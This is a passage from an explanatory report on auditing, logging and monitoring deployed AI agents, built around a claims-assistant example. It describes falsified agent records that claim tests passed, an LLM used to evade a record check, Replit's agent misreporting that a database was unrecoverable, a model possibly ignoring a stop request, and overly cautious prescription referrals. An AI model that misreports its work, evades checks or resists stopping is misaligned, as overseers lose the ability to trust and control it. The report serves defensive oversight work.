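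*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) goes further and gives separate fields to the action the model proposed, the policy check, the human approval, the command that ran and its effects. If the model proposes a payment of £5,200 and the gate refuses it, the entry shows that the payment was attempted but not made. The other three fields record what the agent had read, the versions of its code, and any other agent that delegated the task.

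Ordinary security logs often leave out approvals. A NIST control for audit records, reproduced in Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, requires each record to include the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identities involved, but does not mention approvals. Research systems have similar gaps. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging tools commonly keep inputs and results, but fewer keep the permissions that allowed an action.

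### A chain of three entries

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Here is a chain of three payments, with invented fingerprints shortened from the usual 64 characters to four.

| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14, £320 to a plumber | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:20, £520 to a joiner, approval A-88 | 7c1e | b904 |
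| 3 | 09:31, £180 to a customer | b904 | 2fd6 |

1. The software computes the fingerprint of entry 1, which is 7c1e.
2. It copies 7c1e into entry 2 and computes the fingerprint of the whole of entry 2, including the copied part. It does the same for entry 3.
3. It signs the last fingerprint, 2fd6, with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that fingerprint.
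4. It sends the signed fingerprint to an outside party, such as a public timestamping service.

Suppose someone later changes £520 to £480, so that the payment no longer seems to need approval. The fingerprint of entry 2 changes, but entry 3 still contains the old one, b904, and the mismatch exposes the edit. A forger with access to the private key could also recompute entry 3 and sign the new chain, but its last fingerprint would then differ from the 2fd6 that the outside party holds. The outside copy would also reveal the deletion of entry 3, which would otherwise leave a valid chain of two entries.

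Bindschaedler and colleagues attacked a log of this kind by editing, deleting and reordering entries and by making conflicting copies. The checks detected every attack and raised no false alarms. These checks test *integrity*, meaning whether anyone has changed the record since the software wrote it.

Suppose the harness also paid out £900 at 09:25 and never wrote an entry for it. Nothing in the table changes, and every fingerprint and signature is still valid. An entry 2 that cited an approval nobody gave would also pass the chain's checks. Showing *completeness*, meaning that the log contains every relevant event, requires a record from another source, as Zhao's proof showed. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their system does not attempt it.

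Numbering the log entries helps only if something other than the harness assigns the numbers. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate witnesses that number each event as it passes, so that an omission leaves a visible gap. The insurance company's payment gate could do this, but a payment that bypassed the gate would have no number and so would leave no gap.

### Records that were false from the start

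*Hearsay* (2026), by Dai, Yang and colleagues, provides the best evidence on how much this matters. The study began with the source code of 16 agent frameworks, mostly for programming, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In all 16, only the harness wrote the record. In 14, the harness either kept no lasting record of a session or rewrote or deleted the record in normal operation. The sample includes only frameworks with public source code, so it leaves out Claude Code, for example.

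The researchers then altered one harness so that it wrote false records during 28 runs. In half, it left out the model's first reply, and in the other half, it added a paragraph the model never produced, reporting that every test had passed. A hash chain over the records verified in all 28 runs.

A harness can also leave tool calls out of its records when nobody has tampered with it. In 28 runs of an unmodified copy of the research agent SWE-agent, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records. The missing calls came from 19 of the runs. SWE-agent had rejected 35 of them, 21 because the model made several calls at once and 14 because they included an argument that SWE-agent does not accept. The other two are unexplained.

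The rejected calls never ran, so leaving them out of the log hid only attempts, but attempts matter too. If the claims assistant requested a £5,000 payment to a stranger and the harness discarded the request over a formatting error, that request might be the only early sign of an attack.

### Can a careful reader spot a false record?

Dai and colleagues also made 115 altered copies of genuine records by leaving out, rewriting or inventing one passage in each. Three language models and a human panel judged whether each copy and each original had been altered.

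| Reader | Altered records noticed | Originals wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini noticed the most alterations, but it was suspicious of nearly everything. Claude did best overall, and still missed half.

The models were much better at explaining what had gone wrong in a run. Claude correctly named the fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. An auditor could easily mistake a convincing explanation of an incident for a check of the record behind it. The models made a similar mistake about their own evidence, overstating the share that was corroborated by 18 to 55 percentage points.

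### Adding a second writer

A *second writer* is a component outside the agent's control that keeps its own record of the agent's actions. Dai and colleagues placed one at two points the harness could not bypass. It logged every request and reply between the harness and the model, and every program started and every file changed on the computer where the agent worked.

They compared this ledger with the harness's record, treating anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the record as an invention or a rewrite. This revealed the falsehood in each of the 28 records that had passed the hash chain.

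The most demanding test used 84 new runs with GPT-5.5, and the researchers fixed the rules for the comparison before the first run. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It correctly reported omissions in 15 of the unaltered records, where SWE-agent had dropped calls.

Such a comparison can need a lot of tuning. An earlier test detected 109 of 115 alterations. With only the exceptions the researchers had listed in advance, it wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, most of which contained a final tool output that the harness had never sent back to the model. After the researchers added exceptions for such cases, one false alarm remained.

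They also gave a language model the rules and had it try to slip 100 invented passages past the check. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence succeeded, because the check tested only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. A stricter version, which matches each ledger entry to only one passage, caught all 50 attempts in the second round.

A ledger of the model's messages is not enough by itself. In another experiment, the harness changed failed test results to passes before the model saw them, so the ledger contained the false results. The record of which programs had run exposed all 11 of these cases, with no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

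These were programming tasks of at most seven minutes, on five harnesses, so the detection rates may not carry over to a claims assistant. The ledger could not verify the prompts the harness wrote, and it recorded whether the last command succeeded but not what that command printed. Whoever ran the system could rewrite the ledger, so the researchers assumed that person was honest. The provider's stored copies offer some protection. In the 84 runs, they matched the ledger on all 708 model calls. But when the researchers repeated the test on two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 73% of the calls.

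### Entries that get lost

Logs can also lose entries when several processes write to one file at once. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured this in a system that checks an agent's commands before they run. The log lost 9.66% of its records with two processes writing, 21.93% with four, and 31.32% with eight. With eight, it also had 12 broken lines, and the software that read the log skipped broken lines without a warning.

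A lock that lets only one process write at a time cut the loss to zero, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Without a lock, the insurance company's log would be least reliable after a flood, when the company might run eight copies of the harness to keep up.

A log supplied by a vendor can have gaps too. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes tests of Microsoft's tool for building agents by Datadog, which sells monitoring software. Datadog found four kinds of administrative change that left no log entry, though Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. These included removing an agent's sign-in requirement and switching off the logging of its conversations. Microsoft fixed all four gaps by October 2025, but logging for two of the changes later became unreliable again. In March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem.

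A log can be incomplete without showing it. According to SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026), one commonly used table of Microsoft 365 activity covers only about 40% of the audit log by default, with no sign that the rest is missing. A flaw listed in AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* reportedly let people read files through Copilot without creating an audit log entry.

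Datadog's method is simple enough for any deployer to copy. Its researchers made changes that should have produced log entries, waited 24 hours and searched for them. The insurance company could make 20 test payments of a penny each and look for them in every log. It should do this while the system is busy, because some losses may occur only under load. Even if all 20 turn up, the loss rate could be as high as 14%.

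### Second writers the company already has

Other systems already record most of the assistant's actions, so the insurance company can check them without building a ledger like the one in *Hearsay*.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bank statement | Amount, payee's account, date, payment reference | The reason for the payment and who approved it |
| Mail gateway's log | Sender, recipient, time and attachments | Emails that a supplier sends from its own servers |
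| Authorisation server's log | Who approved what, and when | Whether the action followed |
| Claims database's log | Which customers' files the assistant opened | What it did with their contents |
| Provider's stored copies | What the harness sent to the model and what came back | Actions that didn't involve the model, and any calls the provider did not keep |

Any of these counts for little as a second writer if the team that runs the assistant can edit it.

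Outside services could supply better evidence by signing for what they receive. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a scheme in which each service an agent calls signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The repair-booking service would then produce a receipt for every booking that the harness could not alter or suppress. Figuera acknowledges that a service could collude with whoever runs the agent, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. A large insurer could give them a reason by requiring receipts in its supplier contracts.

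### Matching November's payments

Suppose the company wants to check whether the assistant kept to the first constraint, the £500 limit, in November. The assistant has its own bank account, and the gate gives every payment a unique reference. The company has the harness's log, the gate's log, the approvals log and the bank statement.

1. It starts with the bank statement, which lists 1,214 payments, and looks for each one in the harness's log. Each log entry may match only one payment, or a duplicated entry could pass as genuine. It finds 1,209 matches, so five payments are missing from the log.
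2. It then works in the other direction. The harness's log contains 1,212 payments, so three entries have no counterpart at the bank.
3. It investigates all eight. The two totals differ by only two, so a comparison of totals would have hidden most of the discrepancies.
4. It takes every payment above £500 on the bank statement, whether or not the harness logged it, and looks for an earlier approval with the same claim, payee and amount.
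5. Finally, it takes every approval and looks for the payment.

The eight discrepancies turn out to have ordinary causes, but one is serious.

| Discrepancy | Cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Three payments missing from the harness's log | Two copies of the harness wrote at once; the gate logged all three | The company adds a lock |
| One payment of £640 missing from the log | The repair-booking service charged the account without going through the gate | A possible breach of the limit |
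| One payment of £75 missing from the log | An employee used the account to make a refund | The company bars staff from using the account |
| Two log entries missing from the statement | The bank rejected the payee's details after the harness had logged the request | The harness must log results too |
| One log entry missing from the statement | The assistant paid at 23:58 on 30 November, and the bank dated it 1 December | The company matches it in December |

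Wang and colleagues describe how records in the same format can still mean different things, and the two rejected payments are an example. "Paid" meant that the assistant had asked for a payment in the harness's log, but that the money had left the account on the bank statement.

In step 4, the company finds 37 payments above £500 and approvals for all of them except the £640 payment. If the approvals log is complete and the claim covers payments made through the assistant's tools, the assistant broke its limit in November. Neither the harness's log nor the gate's log showed this, because the payment didn't pass through the harness or the gate.

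In step 5, the company finds two approvals with no matching payment. One expired unused, and the other led to a cheque, revealing a payment route that this account's bank statement doesn't cover.

The same method works for the email rule, with the mail gateway in place of the bank. It is less useful for the confidentiality rule, because no other system records whether a reply disclosed confidential information. Staff can still use the claims database's log to find the conversations that involved two customers' files and read those first.

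### The model's explanation of its actions

Some logs include the reasoning that the model wrote before it acted. If an entry contains the sentence "I have checked that the manager approved this payment", it is evidence that the model wrote that sentence, but only the approvals log can show whether the manager approved the payment.

Adding a log from a second writer doesn't show that the agent's statements are true. When Dai and colleagues gave the models their ledger to read alongside the harness's record, most of what the models cited from the ledger was the agent's own words. The ledger confirmed that the agent had produced those words, not that they were true. An agent's statements can be false, as when Replit's coding agent told its user that he could not restore his deleted database and he then restored it.

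Stated reasoning still helps investigators find where to look. If the model wrote that a customer's letter instructed it to change the payee, an investigator knows which letter to read. But Bindschaedler and colleagues keep reasoning out of their log because its form varies between providers and versions, it can contain private information, and a provider's contract may forbid storing it.

Other tools reconstruct the missing reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues point out that this reconstruction is an inference, not something the agent produced, so the company should label it as inferred and keep it separate from the original record.

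### Full logs and personal data

A full log of the claims assistant would hold medical letters, bank details and neighbours' names for thousands of customers in one place. An employee who browsed it could learn what the confidentiality rule is meant to protect. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) notes that sensitive data may appear in an agent's intermediate messages even when the user never sees it. Logging only the final replies would keep some of this data out of the log, but would also omit the tool calls that an auditor needs.

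How much text the company has to keep depends on the constraint. For the payment limit, it needs amounts, payees, approvals and results, but no conversations. For the email rule, it needs the recipient, the approval and the attachment's fingerprint, but not the attachment. Only the confidentiality rule requires the full messages, because their wording may disclose confidential information.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' design keeps short records with fingerprints, times and tool names in the hash chain, and stores the full content elsewhere in encrypted form. Each event has its own key, so the company can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand without opening the rest. The auditor checks that the decrypted text matches its fingerprint in the chain. This limit on access depends on the company's cooperation, because a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could open everything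 in it.

This separation also lets the company delete an old conversation without breaking the chain, although nobody can then check what the conversation contained. Anyone could discover a short fact, such as an amount from £0.01 to £500, by computing the fingerprint of every possible value and looking for a match. The software should therefore add a long random value to each short fact before computing its fingerprint, and store that value with the encrypted content.

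The company then has to decide how long to keep the text, within legal limits. Microsoft keeps audit logs of interactions with other companies' AI applications for 180 days. If a customer complained that the assistant had told a neighbour about her claim seven months earlier, a log kept for 180 days would no longer exist. The insurance company could keep the short records for years and delete conversations after a few months, except those in which the assistant opened two customers' files.

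## Live monitoring and human approval

A *monitor* checks the assistant's activity against a rule as it happens and raises an alarm when something looks wrong, whereas a log of what the assistant did can go unread for months. The monitor can be a person, a few lines of ordinary software or a second language model that reads every message.

The insurance company has little need for a monitor on its £500 limit, because the gate enforces the limit and the bank statement shows any payments that bypassed it. But no gate can enforce the confidentiality rule and no outside record shows a disclosure, so the best live control for that rule is probably a model that reads each message to a customer. The model can hold a suspicious message until staff have looked at it, or let it through and alert them afterwards. Holding messages prevents some disclosures, but every false alarm keeps a customer waiting.

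### Nine violations and a thousand false alarms

A monitor's *recall* is the share of violations it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions it flags. For example, a large deployer's agents might take 100,000 actions a day, ten of which break a rule, and its monitor might have a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

1. It flags nine of the ten violations.
2. It also flags 1% of the other 99,990 actions, which makes about 1,000 false alarms.
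3. Staff receive about 1,009 alarms, and fewer than one in 100 is real.

If each alarm takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes 34 hours of work a day. Staff who see more than 100 false alarms for each real one may also start to dismiss alarms without reading them.

The cause is the low *base rate*, the share of all actions that break the rule. If one action in 100 broke the rule, the same monitor would find 900 violations and raise 990 false alarms, so nearly half of its alarms would be real.

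A second, slower monitor could recheck the alarms. If it kept 90% of the real ones and discarded 95% of the false ones, staff would see about eight violations and 50 false alarms. This assumes the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated, which is doubtful if both use the same model.

Recall means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100%. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, by Ghanem and Al-Bander, requires an audit report to give both figures or neither.

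### Looking for what the monitor missed

The example contains ten violations, but the deployer knows only about the nine that staff confirmed. Staff can look for others by reading a random sample of the actions that the monitor didn't flag.

If they read 300 unflagged actions and find no violations, the formula for a clean run of tests still allows a violation rate of about 1% among unflagged actions, at 95% confidence. Across almost 99,000 unflagged actions, the monitor could have missed some 980 violations that day. The clean sample is therefore compatible with a recall of 1%, although the true figure is 90%.

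To rule out ten or more missed violations in one day, staff would have to read over 25,000 unflagged actions. They could instead read 300 a day for 100 days. If all 30,000 contained no violations, they could conclude that there were at most about ten missed violations a day on average, provided that the deployment and its use had stayed the same.

Planting known violations gives a more direct estimate of recall. If the deployer feeds 100 of them to the monitor and it flags 90, its recall on violations of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%. The monitor may do worse on other kinds, as Huang's did with the forbidden restorations.

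The deployer should also record when the monitor was running, because an absence of alarms could mean either that there were no violations or that the monitor was broken. A harmless test violation every hour would show that alarms still reach somebody.

### What practitioners told NIST

Deployers will not find a standard method for all this. In March 2026 NIST published a survey of the field, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 members of a wider consortium. The survey sorts monitoring into six categories.

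| Category | What it checks | In the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of claims settled correctly |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Delays and lost connections to the claims database |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Whether customers understand its answers |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Hidden instructions in letters and invoices |
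| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and rules | Breaches of the three constraints |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether some groups of customers wait longer for payment |

Compliance, the category that matters most for showing that a system stays within its constraints, was among the least discussed in both the workshops and the papers. Participants said they lacked standards to monitor against, and some were unsure what to do when a monitor found an anomaly. A deployer that has written down who responds to each alarm, and how fast, is therefore ahead of some of its peers.

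Several other monitoring gaps particularly affect deployers. Verified answers are scarce, and without them nobody can measure recall or tell whether performance has declined. Vendors release new features faster than deployers can work out how to monitor them. Deployers can't see what suppliers' applications do with their data, or what staff do with AI tools on personal accounts. If employees of the insurance company pasted claim files into a chatbot at home, the monitor on the claims assistant would not detect it.

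One participant asked how anyone could trust a company's internal monitoring of its own compliance. Rao and colleagues leave open both that question and how monitoring relates to auditing. Their survey collects experts' opinions and published arguments, so it doesn't establish how common each problem is or which methods work.

### Reviewers that fail together

A company that doubts its monitor may add another, or ask an AI auditor to check the first. The benefit depends on whether the reviewers make different mistakes. Two models from one family share much of their training, so a planted instruction that deceives the assistant may also deceive a monitor built on the same model. A model judge also tends to rate text like its own more highly.

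If two reviewers each miss 10% of violations and their misses are independent, 1% of violations get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both. At a correlation of 1, the figure is 10%, because the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

Ghanem and Al-Bander extend this to larger panels with a formula from survey sampling. Score a reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and let each one miss with probability p. The average score of n independent reviewers has variance p(1 − p)/n. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large. The number of independent reviewers that would give the same variance is

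n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of reviewers is worth more than two independent ones.

| Reviewers | Worth at ρ = 0 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 | Worth at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.67 | 1.09 |
| 9 | 9 | 1.80 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.98 | 1.11 |

Using models from different vendors provides only limited independence. The paper cites a study in which the votes of nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges scored generated text, so the figure may not apply to monitoring an agent.

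People can also fail on the same cases without sharing any components, because some cases are hard for everybody. In a classic software experiment that the paper describes, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. A human reviewer is still a better check on a model than a copy of that model. For a rule such as the payment limit, a short program that compares amounts with approvals is a better check than either.

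Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 in each of three areas (people, technology and evidence), and the lowest grade applies to the whole audit. So an auditor appointed by a regulator still gets 0 overall if it runs the same model as the assistant and relies on the assistant's account of itself. If a vendor won't disclose which model its monitor uses, the technology grade can't exceed 1.

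The paper also calculates how often different audits would detect and report a fault that the agent had missed. An internal team using a second agent from the same family would detect and report 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. An external firm using a different vendor's model, a rule-based checker and records protected against tampering would detect and report at least 77.3% of faults in every class. These figures come from a mathematical model and haven't been measured on a real audit. The researchers chose the model's inputs, including that 90% of failures are common to both same-family agents and that the internal team has a 60% chance of reporting what it finds. The results support using a different kind of reviewer, but a deployer shouldn't quote them as detection rates.

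### What an approval record shows

The insurance company relies on staff to enforce its email rule. An approval tied to the recipient and the attachment proves which email a staff member allowed. To learn whether the staff member checked the email before approving it, an auditor has to look at how the approvers behave over many requests.

| Record | What it can show | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
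| Approval rate | How often staff say yes | A rate of 99% fits a good assistant with careful staff, or careless staff with any assistant |
| Review time | That nobody read a 12-page letter approved in three seconds | A ten-minute review may mean that the approver went for coffee |
| Overrides | That staff sometimes refuse or correct a request | Whether they were right, and what they let through |
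| Workload | How much time each request could have received | How staff used that time |

Workload is easy to overlook. An employee who receives 200 requests an hour has 18 seconds to review each one, whatever the policy requires. After a flood, requests multiply while the number of approvers stays the same. Participants in NIST's workshop also asked how human review could keep up with rapid growth in a system's use.

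Even people with time and training can defer too much to a machine, a tendency known as *automation bias*. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured this in 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group rated about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy still fell from 82% to under 50%.

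People can also approve an agent's actions out of habit. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company found that new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had apparently moved from approving each step to watching for problems.

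### Planting errors for the approvers

The company can measure its approvers the way it measures its monitor, by planting errors among the real requests. A planted email might attach the wrong customer's medical letter or go to an address with one character changed. The mail gateway must hold back the planted email even if an approver accepts it.

Suppose staff review 1,000 real emails and 50 planted ones that contain errors. They catch 35 of the planted emails, a recall of 70%, with a plausible range from 55% to 82%. If ten of the real emails also contained errors, staff with that recall would on average stop seven and approve three. Those three would have valid approvals, so an auditor who matched every sent email to an approval would find full compliance with the email rule.

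The planted errors should vary in difficulty, and the company should also count good emails that staff wrongly refuse. Staff should know that tests happen but not which requests are tests. If one request in 20 is a test, however, approvers may read more carefully than they would when real errors turn up once in 1,000 requests. Spreading the 50 tests over several months makes them more realistic but delays the result.

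### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing a gradual withdrawal of human approval. In October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health began issuing initial prescriptions for topical acne treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can select only from pre-approved treatments and doesn't cover severe acne. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

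A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The system then prescribes by itself up to the 500th patient, and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the second stage as covering 500 patients rather than 400.

If the physicians found nothing wrong at any stage, the results would support the following limits on the rate at which they would reject prescriptions. The weekly sample of 20 is assumed for illustration.

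| Stage | Clean result | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before issue | 100 patients | 3.0% |
| Daily review after issue | 400 patients | 0.75% |
| Daily review, if the stage has 500 patients of its own | 500 patients | 0.6% |
| One weekly sample | 20 patients | 14% |
| Forty weekly samples | 800 patients | 0.37% |

The first stage protects patients best but provides the weakest evidence about the AI, because it is short. It also tests the AI and the physician together. If physicians notice only 80% of bad prescriptions, a first stage in which they find none puts an upper bound of 3.7% on the true rate. A physician who sees the same photographs as the AI may miss the same things, such as a rash that only looks like acne.

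A first stage with no disagreements should raise some suspicion. Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. At 96% agreement, 100 prescriptions would produce about four disagreements, and the chance of none would be under 2%. An auditor who saw none would want to know whether the system had improved, the cases were easier or the physicians had stopped looking closely.

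In the second stage, the patient may already have started the treatment when the physician finds a mistake. The review can still limit the harm and measure the error rate, but it can no longer prevent the error. The third stage is better at confirming a steady error rate over months than at catching a sudden change. If an update made 2% of prescriptions wrong, a sample of 20 would include a wrong one only a third of the time, so the fault would go unnoticed for three weeks on average. None of the stages covers enough patients to rule out a serious error that affects one in 10,000.

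In an older Utah pilot, Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Physicians review its output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the physician asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case and usually found the request unnecessary. Either the first or the second physician accepted the renewal in 97% of cases.

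The system had two chances to pass in the 97% figure, because a second physician saw only the cases where the first had objected. The second physician might also have objected to some of the cases that the first approved. To compare the physicians fairly, the company could give a random sample of all cases to a second physician who doesn't know the first one's verdict. The system sent the other 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed a small sample, and the state has since started an independent review.

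In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of the board's 14 members (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

Permission to run a pilot is weak evidence that a system is safe. Utah's contract with Nolla Health, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), relaxes certain rules for 12 months, states that this is not an endorsement, and leaves the company fully responsible for monitoring the system. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the state has also drafted a bill that defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider's evaluation of the particular output for the particular patient before the patient receives it.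 The acne pilot's later stages would not meet that definition, because review comes afterwards or covers only a sample.

### Practising the stop

An alarm is useful only if somebody can stop the system in time. Typing "stop" into the chat is a request, like a rule in the prompt, and the model may not comply. A dependable stop works outside the model, by revoking its permissions, closing the payment gate and shutting down the harness. The company can test this in a *stop drill*.

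A good drill interrupts the assistant in the middle of a claim, with an email waiting and a payment about to go out. For the insurance company it might run like this:

1. The monitor receives a planted violation at 14:00:00, and the drill's organisers note the time.
2. The employee on duty, who hasn't been told about the drill, reads the alarm and orders a stop at 14:06:00.
3. The payment gate refuses all requests from 14:06:02, and the harness shuts down at 14:06:05.
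4. The mail gateway's log shows a last email leaving at 14:09:40, because it was already in the queue.
5. Staff look for anything still running, such as a second copy of the harness or a booking that the repair service will confirm later.

The gateway's log shows the stop three minutes and 40 seconds after the order, whereas the harness's log would show it after five seconds. By the gateway's log, almost ten minutes passed between the violation and the stop. An agent that takes 100,000 actions a day would take nearly 700 in those ten minutes if nothing slowed it down. Most of the delay came before the order, so a clearer rule about who may use the switch would help more than a faster switch.

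Drills should also cover difficult conditions, such as a night shift, a manager on holiday or a crashed monitor. The company needs to decide beforehand whether the assistant keeps working when its monitor is down. It should also check that staff can handle the open claims by hand, because a manager who fears a backlog during a flood may hesitate to stop the assistant.

Twelve successful monthly drills in a row would still be consistent with a failure rate of 22%. An auditor will learn more from each drill's times and conditions, and the faults it exposed, than from the count of successes. After this drill, the company would change the gateway so that a stop also holds queued emails, then repeat the drill to see whether the last email leaves sooner.

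## What the model's provider can supply and what can be checked from outside

The insurance company can plant test cases and run stop drills on its own system, but it can't look inside the model. It knows about the model only from the provider's documents and the answers it gets through the interface.

### What the documents cover

A *system card* is a provider's report on a model at release. A *model specification*, or spec, describes how the provider intends the model to behave. Deployers also receive usage terms, version notices and, sometimes, summaries of external tests.

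| Document | What it covers | Use to the insurance company | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The provider's tests and safeguards | Known weaknesses to test for, such as obeying instructions hidden in a letter | The company's own prompt, documents and tools |
| Model specification | Intended behaviour | Whether it conflicts with the company's constraints | Actual behaviour |
| Usage terms | What customers may do with the model | Whether claims handling and security testing are allowed | How the model behaves |
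| Version and retirement notices | Which versions are on offer, and when each one ends | When to repeat the evaluation | Changes that the provider doesn't count as a new version |
| Summary of outside tests | What reviewers examined and concluded | A second opinion on the provider's account | Anything the reviewers couldn't see |

None of these documents covers the company's own constraints, so they are most useful for deciding what to test.

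The value of an outside review depends on its terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of a provider's report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any of it. They state that Anthropic redacted nothing, that their conclusions didn't change, and that they expect different terms in future. Because they worked only from the report, their review can help a reader judge Anthropic's reasoning but can't confirm the facts Anthropic reported.

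### Does the model follow its specification?

In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Chan examines how well outsiders can tell whether a model adheres to its developer's spec. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published specs when Chan wrote. Outsiders can look at how a model behaves or at the process its developer follows, and Chan finds gaps in both kinds of evidence.

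Some violations are hard to notice because users may not realise that a model has manipulated them. Tests can miss the conditions of real use, such as extremely long conversations. When a provider does disclose an incident, readers often can't tell whether it was isolated or part of a pattern.

A spec may also describe behaviour that no published test covers. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex discusses actions that destroy data, but Chan found no clear test of whether the model pauses for approval when it should. A deployer that relies only on telling the model to ask first would need that test.

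Chan uses xAI as the example for process. Its chatbot Grok made frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025 after an unauthorised change to its system prompt. The risk framework xAI published the next month described no measures against such changes.

Chan wants providers to publish a test result for every behaviour in a spec, or explain why there is none. Providers would also report results from after release and compile significant violations. A deployer might still learn little from the difference between scores of 95% and 98%, because providers' tests differ and some behaviours are harder to instil. Pressure for good scores could also lead providers to write vaguer specs.

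Chan suggests that deployers might publish specs too, because a provider with millions of users is unlikely to write rules for one trade. The insurance company could start its spec with its three constraints.

### One name, several possible models

The company's test results hold only while the provider serves the same model. Some model names refer to whichever version is newest, so the company should request a fixed version where the provider offers one. Even then, *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is only the seller's claim, and nothing in the response proves it.

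The model a seller provides may differ from the one it advertises. The seller may run the right model on different software, or save money by storing its weights with less numerical precision (*quantization*). It may serve a cheaper model for some or all requests. It may also recognise test questions and send only those to the advertised model. Some of these differences are ordinary engineering, and answers alone aren't enough to establish which one occurred or whether anyone intended it.

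The temptation is greatest for resellers, which charge for an expensive model and choose where to send each request.

### Comparing answers with a reference

A deployer can test whether a reseller is serving the model it claims to by asking questions and comparing the answers with the genuine model's. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge.

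1. The tester asks the genuine model, through its official interface, for obscure facts with numerical answers. It repeats each question under different settings and keeps those that always get the same answer, right or wrong.
2. It asks the remaining questions again, to measure how often the genuine model disagrees with its earlier answers. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 4.3% of 681 questions. Allowing for chance, its true rate could be about 6.4%.
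3. It puts the same questions to the reseller and counts the disagreements. With these figures, a disagreement rate above about 8% would be too high to put down to chance.

A wrong answer is useful if the model repeats it, because other models are less likely to make the same mistake.

Fang and colleagues tried this test on 16 commercial models. The test detected all 155 substitutions that could have benefited a seller and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. A later round with newer models also had no false alarms in 28 such comparisons. Together, these 44 comparisons are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of 6.6%. One test cost $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, plus a small initial cost to prepare the questions.

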